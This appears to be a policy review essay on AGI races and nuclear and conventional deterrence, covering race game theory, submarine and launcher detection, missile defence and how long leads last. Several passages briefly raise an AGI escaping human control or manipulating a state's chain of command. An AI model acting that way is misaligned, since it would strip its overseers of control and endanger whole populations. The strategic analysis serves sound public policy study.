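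*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that an intelligence explosion could rapidly widen even a small lead held by the first group to automate AI research. The leading country could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects while building up its economy, its industry and eventually its armed forces. On this view, a government that waited for clear proof of its rival's superiority could be too late to catch up.

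Speed may also have benefits of its own. AGI that humans controlled could cure diseases and increase economic growth, and a delay would postpone these benefits. Safety researchers may also need more capable systems, because findings about weak systems may not apply to strong ones and because capable AI could help with the research. Kreps and colleagues suggest that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable, which is a separate argument because it does not require anyone to win.

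These ideas have influenced American policy. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, general concern about misuse of AI turned into concern about China around 2021 and 2022. Washington came to support American companies pursuing AGI while trying to slow China down. In 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

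### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main assumptions behind an American project to build superintelligence, but argues that they make the project self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, then China and Russia would have a reason to attack the project while they still could. If the project's security were poor, they could steal the technology instead, and the United States would lose its lead.

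Losing control also becomes more dangerous, because a system that could, by assumption, defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene against it. A sudden jump would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control. Even if humans kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it against their own country, so a project meant to protect liberal democracy might make a coup much easier.

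This is a serious problem for anyone who expects superintelligence to bring sudden dominance. It is less serious for a government that only wants to stay somewhat ahead, and Katzke and Futerman point out that this goal does not require a race to superintelligence. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is. They give reasons to think the risk is greater under the racers' assumptions, but an official who started with a very low estimate of the risk could accept all those reasons and still want to race.

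Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above about 11 per cent.

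They concede that racing can still be rational. In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it does not build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and that this would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it should build. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would reverse this conclusion.

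A government might also choose to wait if it considered losing control the worst outcome. If China were as good as the United States at keeping control of AGI, waiting would carry a 2 per cent risk of losing control and an 18 per cent risk of Chinese dominance. A government that considered losing control more than two and a quarter times as bad as Chinese dominance should then wait. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Their own argument does not depend on governments being this selfless.

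Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion, starting from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, a mutual race 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone nothing. They then reduce the value of a mutual race to 1, because racing increases several catastrophic risks. Even if researchers learned to align AGI, people could misuse it, a rival could start a war to stop its development, or societies could gradually hand over power to it. The race is now worse for both players, but neither has a reason to leave it, since racing alone is still worth 4 and holding back alone is still worth nothing.

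The incentive changes only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone to 3. They doubt that being first would bring a decisive advantage, because a rival slightly behind might still be able to resist, and one further behind could steal the leading model. They note that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding a determined attack by a powerful state. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation could bring benefits such as shared safety research. This creates a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, but a state would now need to think its rival had more than a one in three chance of holding back before it would do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their numbers beyond the order, but a government cannot work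 out how much trust it needs from the order alone.

There are good reasons to doubt that racing helps safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Much of their work is testing for danger, which is of little use if the race keeps developers from stopping when they find it. Laws and international agreements also take time, and better AI may not speed them up much.

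Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to do so. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. This is plausible, but it is the hardest part of their case to prove, and a government that wrongly relied on it would receive the worst payoff in every version of their game.

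### Is China racing?

The evidence that China is racing to AGI is weak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for the idea in China's public rhetoric, its investment or the way it concentrated resources. Abraham and colleagues note that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues also doubted that China was racing.

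Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think the United States was in a race in 2025 either. They point to limited government investment in the most advanced systems, the movement of researchers between countries, and the many leading models that developers had released for anyone to download. They define racing strictly, as acting mainly to reach AGI before others do. Companies can compete fiercely, and cut corners on safety, without their governments racing in this sense. Tan cites faster AI development in both countries in 2024 and 2025 as support for his model, but ordinary commercial competition could also explain it.

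Most of this evidence is from 2025, and China's priorities may have changed since. A secret project is possible, although Katzke and Futerman think its data centres and energy use would be hard to hide. A government that had no interest in racing and mainly wanted AI for its factories could still deploy an unsafe system. Tan's model depends on whether it would do so if the United States waited, which investment figures cannot show.

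Beijing's answer may also depend on what Washington does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if the United States races to build AGI, it could convince China that it has to race too. Frelinger and Mueller favour measures that do not require guessing Beijing's answer correctly, such as making AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of development.

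## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed state

The case for racing to AGI is strongest if the winner could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, which strategists call a splendid first strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make this possible by using sensors to find the weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) accept that AGI might be able to disarm a nuclear state, but they think this is far from obvious.

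Silos stay in one place, so a state's second-strike capability depends mainly on weapons that its enemies cannot find. According to *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, hiding weapons has always been cheaper than hardening them. Finding hidden weapons means picking a weak signal out of noise, which machine learning does unusually well. An attacker who missed some weapons could still try to block the launch order or shoot down the missiles.

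### Finding submarines

A missile submarine can stay underwater for months, somewhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. But the ocean distorts sound, submarines are getting quieter, and commercial shipping is adding background noise. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, Winter-Levy said that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another.

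AI could help find submarines by picking faint sounds out of the noise and combining them with other clues, such as the slight disturbance a steel hull causes in the local magnetic field, or the wake a moving submarine can leave on the surface, which satellite radar might detect. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would really improve detection, and only incrementally. He saw no meaningful near-term threat to the submarines that are hard to find today.

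Pimpale has more faith in satellites. He thinks a dense constellation could sweep the oceans with radar and lasers, and that in clear weather the lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. He accepts that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, and that underwater drones would then have to follow the submarines. AI could make these drones better at operating alone, but they would still need power and a way to send messages through seawater. Winter-Levy expects that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones.

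The submarines' owners would also respond, for example by building quieter boats, jamming sensors, or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Clark and Walton, writing for the Hudson Institute, describe protected waters that America's adversaries have filled with sensors and can defend with aircraft, ships and mines. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the technologies that threaten missile submarines can also protect them. James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, passes on Andrew Lim's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

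Submarines have been easier to find in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach the open Atlantic. American submarines could sail straight into deep ocean from either coast. Cote (2019) therefore argues that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. AI could expose one country's submarines while leaving another's safe. But Winter-Levy says that even during the Cold War, the United States never tracked Soviet submarines well enough for a splendid first strike. Finding nearly all of an enemy's submarines is not enough, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

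### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews can hide the trucks under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. AI can help more here than at sea, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign intelligence services pictures for training recognition software. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* reports that the US military has been spending more on secret research into using AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

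An attacker does not need to know a mobile launcher's exact position to destroy it. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher could be with nuclear warheads, so an attacker with better tracking needs fewer warheads. A launcher travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. After six minutes, the area is less than 80 square kilometres. A launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large in the same time.

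The attacker still has to find every launcher deep inside enemy territory and hit them all within minutes or hours. Cheap countermeasures make this much harder. Lalwani cites Thomas MacDonald's work on covering roads with netting and building decoys that look and move like launchers. Suppose the attacker has 200 warheads and the defender has 100 launchers. If the defender adds 300 convincing decoys, the attacker can aim at only half of the 400 targets, and about 50 launchers will escape. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, though this would be very provocative.

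AI analysis has its own weaknesses. A system trained on pictures of launchers in parades may not recognize one under a net in a forest. Software can also miss things that a human would see, and Jingjie He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, cites research on patterned patches designed to hide objects from aerial detection systems. The defender can use AI too. Lalwani points to Geist's argument that AI could improve military deception enough to offset its advantages for surveillance.

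Launchers can hide only once they have left their bases. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attacker would know where to find them. In a surprise attack, only the submarines at sea would be in unknown positions. A government can avoid this danger by sending its launchers out earlier, but in a crisis its rival may take that as preparation for war.

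### Intercepting surviving missiles

A state with good missile defences would not need to destroy everything on the ground, but it would have to track missiles travelling at around 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within about 30 minutes. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. If the United States fired four interceptors at each incoming missile and their failures were unrelated, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping that missile. But it would run out of interceptors after 11 missiles, and the chance that at least one of the 11 had got through would be more than one in three.

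AI could predict missile paths more accurately, help design lighter interceptors and distinguish warheads from decoys. But to learn to tell warheads and decoys apart, it would need reliable data on the enemy's decoys. The enemy has a strong incentive to hide this data, and Winter-Levy suggests that the enemy could run misleading missile tests when it expects others to watch.

The attacker in this scenario also has to stop missiles designed to evade its defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that China and Russia developed low-flying cruise missiles and manoeuvring hypersonic missiles specifically to evade American warning sensors. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a weapon delivered another way. Fearon mentions underwater drones and smuggling, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

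Missile defence has also been more expensive than attack. In Pimpale's example, an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. He thinks AI could reverse this by automating most of the engineering. If interceptors cost $100,000 while the enemy's missiles still cost $1 million, the side with better AI could build more interceptors than its enemy could build missiles. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

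This is the most serious reply to the claim that attackers will always find missile defences easy to overwhelm, but Pimpale's example requires the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold. He forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. Pimpale examines two space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend between 31 and 51 per cent of their money on producing and operating their products. If AI made all their research and administration free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, production and operating costs would also have to fall by about two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale gives a reason to think they might. A device that satellites use to work out which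 way they are pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because testing and development account for most of the price. It is less clear whether the same is true of whole interceptors. The defender could also use AI to make its missiles cheaper, even if its AI was a few years behind.

### Disabling command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, people and equipment through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. The American system has more than 150 parts, including ground radars, airborne command posts and satellites that detect the heat of a launch. An attacker who cut the enemy's leaders off from their forces might prevent retaliation without finding any of the enemy's submarines.

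Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, and also the hardest to assess. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI can already break into a company's servers, but nuclear forces are a harder target. They run on several separate networks with different software, and some parts may use no digital technology. Goldstein and Salib point out that nobody can directly hack a weapon with no network connection, but the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. For messages that have to travel by radio, Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes.

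The attacker would probably have to get into the network well in advance and stay there undetected. If the defender found the intruder, it might think an attack had begun. The attacker could not safely practise on the real network, and a replica would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most closely guarded systems in the world.

Cyberattacks could still help an attacker by causing delay. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but AI might find flaws that made its operators less confident in what they saw. Missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about ten minutes, so a few minutes of doubt could matter. But the effect would be temporary, and Fearon notes the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

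Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. As *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains, by most accounts it would have given local commanders the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

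### How many weapons would survive

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 mobile launchers and has the same chance of destroying each, whatever happens to the others. The last column gives the result for a force of 10 launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 5 | 0.6 per cent | 60 per cent |
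| 99 per cent | 1 | 37 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |

An attack that is 95 per cent effective against each of 100 launchers would almost never prevent retaliation, because the chance of destroying them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent, the attacker has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one launcher, and it would still have to deal with the submarines.

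Missile defence greatly changes this calculation. If each launcher carries one missile and the attacker's defence stops 80 per cent of the missiles that survive the first strike, the chance that a particular missile gets through falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. On average one missile will reach its target, and the chance that none does is 37 per cent. A mediocre defence therefore helps the attacker as much as raising the effectiveness of its first strike from 95 to 99 per cent.

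All this assumes that the launchers survive or fail independently, and a shared weakness would change the result. Suppose all 100 launchers need the same command network to fire, and the attacker only tries to disable that network, with a 95 per cent chance of success. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being useless, and on average five can fire, but the chance that none can fire rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent. A class of submarines that all made the same telltale sound would have a similar problem. Separate networks and different kinds of weapon are therefore worth more than a count of them would indicate.

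Attackers can have shared weaknesses too. A decoy that fools their software in one place may fool it everywhere. A one in ten risk of such a flaw would cut an attacker's chance of destroying all 100 launchers from 90 per cent to 81 per cent. The attacker might have no way of knowing how large that risk was.

How many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack depends on how much damage the attacker's government would accept. That is a political question, and the answer probably varies with the leader and the stakes. Many academic strategists think the attacker must be almost certain of destroying everything, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. The American government has long preferred damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could matter a great deal even if it never enabled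 a splendid first strike, which would destroy the enemy's whole arsenal. If Washington thought it could limit the damage, its threats to escalate might become more believable.

### Why sceptics expect deterrence to survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably will not end nuclear deterrence. The attacker has to solve several very hard problems at once, without a rehearsal, while the defender only has to make the outcome uncertain. Simple measures such as netting and decoys are often enough for that, so the defender does not need AI as good as its rival's. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States did not launch such an attack even when it was the only country with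 the bomb.

They are less confident about a fast intelligence explosion, because AI might then improve more quickly than other states could adapt. Rivals would still notice a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a vast missile shield, and would have time to respond, but they might not notice if it suddenly became much better at analysing data it already collected. Winter-Levy thinks that even then, governments would take time to test the new capability and change their military plans around it.

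Fearon's chapter, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, is more categorical. He argues that AGI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only by providing a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects neither. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and a great deal of hardware. Nobody can test the whole operation, so he does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success. AGI also could not know information that does not exist yet, such as which plan a general will choose by tossing a coin in private.

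Fearon also draws on Geist's argument that combining data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable, meaning no physically possible computer could do it. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, although an approximate answer is less useful to an attacker who must find every submarine.

The sceptics' best argument is probably that an attacker cannot test a first strike, since this would remain true even if the technology worked. But the defender cannot run a full test either, so it cannot be certain that enough of its forces would survive.

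### Methods that nobody can foresee

A superintelligence might disarm a nuclear state in a way that no human has thought of. The countermeasures discussed above address known threats, so they cannot rule this out. Winter-Levy acknowledges this possibility, and experts have underestimated military technology before. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) notes that North Korea developed a hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles faster than most American groups expected. Those weapons, however, made a weak state harder to disarm.

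In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. When the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would already be 50 years beyond what its designers had expected at the end of the submarine's service life. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and it leaves out any similar progress in hiding submarines.

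Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, then whatever the defence, someone can imagine an AGI that defeats it. He thinks such powers would also make racing to build AGI pointless, because nobody could safely trust their own government with them. He makes an exception to his general scepticism for mass mind control, though he considers it fanciful. He admits he does not know what a state could do if AGI could manipulate everyone in its chain of command, but he thinks the state would then have worse problems than the safety of its missiles.

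Fearon is right that a claim with no limits on AI's abilities does not help planners decide how many submarines to build. But its supporters could make it testable by saying what they expect to happen before a first strike becomes possible.

A navy could test new AI methods by having operators search for its own submarines without knowing where they were, while the crews tried to deceive them. If the operators could follow every submarine for weeks, this would be strong evidence that the ocean was becoming transparent, at least for submarines of that kind. An army could run similar trials with mobile launchers and decoys. Researchers could test the assumption behind Pruet and colleagues' scenario by checking whether improvements in sensing that once took ten years were now taking one. Pimpale's argument is the easiest to test, because he predicts that satellites and interceptors will be much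 cheaper by the mid-2030s. If AI had automated most engineering by then but prices had only halved, his argument would be much weaker.

If increasingly capable AI systems repeatedly fail in trials, people should be less willing to assume that the next system will succeed. But failed trials would not rule out a later discovery, and governments would keep many successful trials secret.

### Large and small arsenals

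A small nuclear force is much easier to disarm than a large one. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would probably destroy all the launchers in a force of 10, but would have almost no chance of destroying all of them in a force of 100. Existing missile defences also matter more against a small force. The 44 American interceptors might stop a few North Korean missiles, but Russia could easily overwhelm them.

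The size of an arsenal is not the only factor, however. The United Kingdom's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, so its deterrent is more exposed to a breakthrough in anti-submarine warfare than a force that also has mobile launchers. An attack on one ally could also bring in others, so, as Pimpale points out, an attacker might have to disarm several NATO members at once.

An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor tracking by hitting larger areas. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American space-based radar system could track China's mobile missiles persistently, but still concluded that the missiles might not survive an attack, because the United States had so many warheads.

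A small nuclear state can quickly improve its chance of keeping some launchers after an attack. If each launcher has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, doubling the force from 10 to 20 reduces the chance of losing all of them from 60 to 36 per cent. But if the state fears an attack before the new launchers are ready, it may choose a faster and more dangerous response.

### When a state wrongly believes it is vulnerable

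A government does not know exactly how well its rival can find its weapons. If the rival actually has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each of 10 launchers, the chance of losing all 10 is about one in a thousand. But if the government believes the rival's chance against each launcher is 95 per cent, it will think it is more likely than not to lose all 10, and it will act on that belief.

A nuclear-armed state that feared being disarmed might adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This would save missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. The government might also let officers launch without orders from the top in case its leaders died. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States, where only the president can order a launch, might delegate this authority if it feared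 assassination by AI-guided drones. Some states might build machines that would launch automatically unless someone regularly sent a code to stop them. Each of these measures makes retaliation more certain, but also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

Less dramatic precautions also carry risks. Winter-Levy notes that mobile launchers are more likely to have accidents when driven faster. A state that reduces radio contact with its forces to avoid interception may find it harder to correct a mistake.

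The slower response is to build more weapons, which risks an arms race. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, China and Russia are already trying to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Pimpale expects a belief in future AI breakthroughs to encourage arms build-ups and launch on warning long before anyone has built the satellites and interceptors. He could therefore be right about this behaviour even if he is wrong about costs.

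*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. People often overestimate new technologies for a period. During such a period, a state might wrongly think it could disarm its rival, and the rival might share that mistaken belief and fear for its weapons.

Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a first strike just because AGI has improved its chances of success. He worries more about a severe crisis or the start of a war, when each side might fear the other was about to attack.

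## Conventional military power and deterrence below the nuclear level

A country whose nuclear weapons are safe can still lose wars that matter to it. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States and few would have believed a nuclear threat over it. Nuclear powers usually fight over such stakes with conventional forces, often through proxies, and the side with the better forces can generally expect to win. Goldstein and Salib therefore think that a state with a large lead in AGI might start more such wars without greatly raising the risk of an all-out nuclear war, provided it did not invade other nuclear powers. If the United States lost the AGI race, it could no longer police the world, but it could still defend its own territory. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the winner's position subnuclear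 dominance.

Conventional deterrence works mostly by denial. AGI could weaken it by letting an attacker win quickly and with few losses, but it could also help the defender.

### From software to fielded forces

AGI alone would not give a state military power. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* predicts that it would cause strategic surprise only if a state integrated it into its armed forces. How long integration takes depends on what the state wants the AGI to do.

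The most obvious military use of AGI is designing weapons. Goldstein and Salib imagine a "country of geniuses", a phrase they take from Dario Amodei, working on hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons. But suppose a new missile takes eight years, with 24 months for design, 18 for testing, 12 for contracting, 30 to equip a factory and build a useful number, and 12 to train the crews, one step after another. If AGI makes design ten times faster, the missile still takes more than six years, and production is the slowest step. Halving the time for testing and production would save slightly more. AGI could help with that too, by simulating tests or planning the factory, but engineers would still have to flight-test the missile and wait for machine tools and rocket motors.

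According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), combat has cut the time it takes to develop AI-enabled weapons from years to months. Cheap drones suit this pace because engineers can change the software overnight and test it at the front the next day. Manufacturing the drones is the slowest step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if military strength depends mainly on the number of weapons such as drones, slow progress in robotics would limit how quickly AI could produce a decisive advantage.

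Losses also continue after the first battle. The political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that no system survives for long in battle between equally matched opponents, because anything that works becomes the enemy's main target. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. An army with AGI would therefore need a constant supply of new machines, and the rate of resupply would limit what the AGI could achieve. Existing stocks provide little reserve. A September 2026 study among CNAS's *Featured Reports* found that the war with Iran had heavily depleted American munitions, including high-end missile interceptors.

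AGI could be used in cyber operations without building new factories. Mitre asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. Such a model could start looking for weaknesses in enemy networks at once. Getting into a particular network and learning enough about the equipment behind it to cause lasting damage would take longer. Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to outperform humans in cyber operations, but he notes that even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal, cyberattacks have not disabled a whole society. He adds that AGI would have no reliable way into systems with no outside connection, though the Stuxnet malware did get into an isolated Iranian enrichment plant, probably on USB drives. Defenders could also use AGI to find their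 own weaknesses, but replacing old control equipment in ports and power stations takes much longer than finding the flaw.

AGI could also advise a general staff soon after its release. Weisiger doubts that better planning would bring easy victories, because armies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an invader can land on either of two beaches and the defender can guard only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, even a perfect planner will meet the defending army half the time. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had recognized the deception sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off the German army. An AGI might have identified the German plan as the best available, but the plan would still have been a gamble. A planner that could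 see where the defenders were would do much better, which makes surveillance more important than clever strategy. Training officers is probably the slowest step in using AGI for planning, because they have to learn when to trust it. Weisiger expects early military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

Economic growth would take longest to affect a war, but it could matter most because it would pay for everything else. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 3, the first will be 39 per cent larger after five years and nearly twice as large after ten. Regulation could slow this growth, as could the time needed to build power stations and factories and to reorganise firms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents this argument and the reply that AGI, unlike electricity, might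 overcome the obstacles to its own use. Firms are also adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity, which makes a delay of several decades less likely, although a chatbot is much easier to adopt than a steelworks is to build.

### A sudden weapon or a gradual shift

Mitre drew his Senate testimony from a February 2025 paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. They name five hard problems that AGI poses for national security. The first is the sudden "wonder weapon", such as a disabling cyberattack. The second is a systemic shift in military power as armed forces adopt AGI at scale, which could change whether it is easier to hide or to find, whether precision matters more than numbers, and whether armies do better with central or decentralised command. The other three are that AGI might teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, that it might act as an independent entity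 beyond human control, and that the race between states to get it might itself cause instability.

A wonder weapon would favour whoever had AGI first, but a systemic shift might not. Mitre cites Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation for the view that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. A government worried about wonder weapons will therefore want to speed up its laboratories, while one worried about a systemic shift will spend more on procurement and training. In a June 2025 talk, Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. For example, racing to get a wonder weapon first would add to instability.

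Mitre told the Senate that AGI was plausible, and that its pace and consequences were uncertain and hotly debated. In a later essay, he and Predd accept AGI as "a technically credible possibility" because they think assuming the opposite would leave the United States intellectually unprepared if AGI arrived. This is a good reason to plan for AGI, but it is not evidence that a wonder weapon is likely.

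The CNAS study, by Jacob Stokes, takes AGI as given and examines how China or the United States might gain or lose power. New military capabilities are only one of its five mechanisms, alongside economic growth, influence over the world's information, loss of control, and the political effects that follow. The study looks at the choices each government would face while both were pursuing AGI, when one was close, when only one had it, and when both did. It warns that these phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. The leader might then not know it was ahead, which would make its lead harder to exploit.

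Weisiger, who takes no position on whether AGI is near, thinks many of the military benefits of faster decisions will come well before it. He argues that AI will widen the gap between armed forces that use it effectively and those that do not, but that AGI will give a smaller edge over another advanced military. This seems right for familiar kinds of battle but is less convincing for a wonder weapon that nobody can yet describe. Weisiger's reply is mainly that past innovations have prompted countermeasures, but those took time to develop, and a short war might end before they were ready.

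### How long a lead could last

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could be decisive, because it could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a related idea, in which AI eventually lets the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

The American lead over China in AI seems to be a matter of months. In April 2026, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, put the gap between the two countries' most advanced models at two to three months, down from an assumed lead of more than a year. Press coverage of the CNAS study that September also gave a lead of months, citing the research group Epoch AI. These figures are rough, because the gap depends on which tests are used and comparisons of released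 models leave out those that companies haven't released. The figures also don't measure how well either country's armed forces use AI.

A country can easily lose a short lead in software while it is fielding the forces that use it. Suppose the United States develops a military AGI three months before China, but needs 36 months to field forces that use it, while China needs 24. China will field its forces nine months before the United States. If both countries need 36 months, the American advantage in the field will last only three months.

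If an intelligence explosion sped up AI research tenfold, a three-month lead would contain two and a half years of progress at today's rate. But China would still reach the same point three months later if it followed the same path. To turn the lead into lasting dominance, the United States would have to use those months to stop China from catching up, and most new weapons, with the main exception of cyber operations, would not be ready in time. The claim of lasting dominance therefore depends less on armies of drones than on whether the leader could cripple its rival's AI projects very quickly and would be willing to take the risk.

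The rival could also steal the technology. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Stokes thinks that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technological secrets systematically, and that they might need to build new capabilities. A thief who copied a trained model would avoid most of the cost of developing it, but would still need chips to run it. The copy would also soon be out of date if the leader kept improving the original. Theft would be most useful to a country with plenty of factories, which could build what the stolen model designed.

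Rivals may be able to copy a military advantage without stealing the technology. The United States held long leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons, but the defence analyst Scharre (2026) expects no such advantage in drones and AI, because smaller states and armed groups can get them too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a learning community that trades battlefield lessons and develops systems together. Much of this evidence concerns cheap drones and existing AI. A superintelligence that ran only in a few well-guarded data centres might spread more slowly, although rivals could still learn from the weapons it designed once those were used in combat.

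### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms the island but has no treaty obligation to defend it. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a war could begin with each hoping to keep it conventional. CNAS (2023), published well before most work on AGI strategy, listed ways AI could make conflict more likely. In one of them, separate AI improvements combine to give China a military edge.

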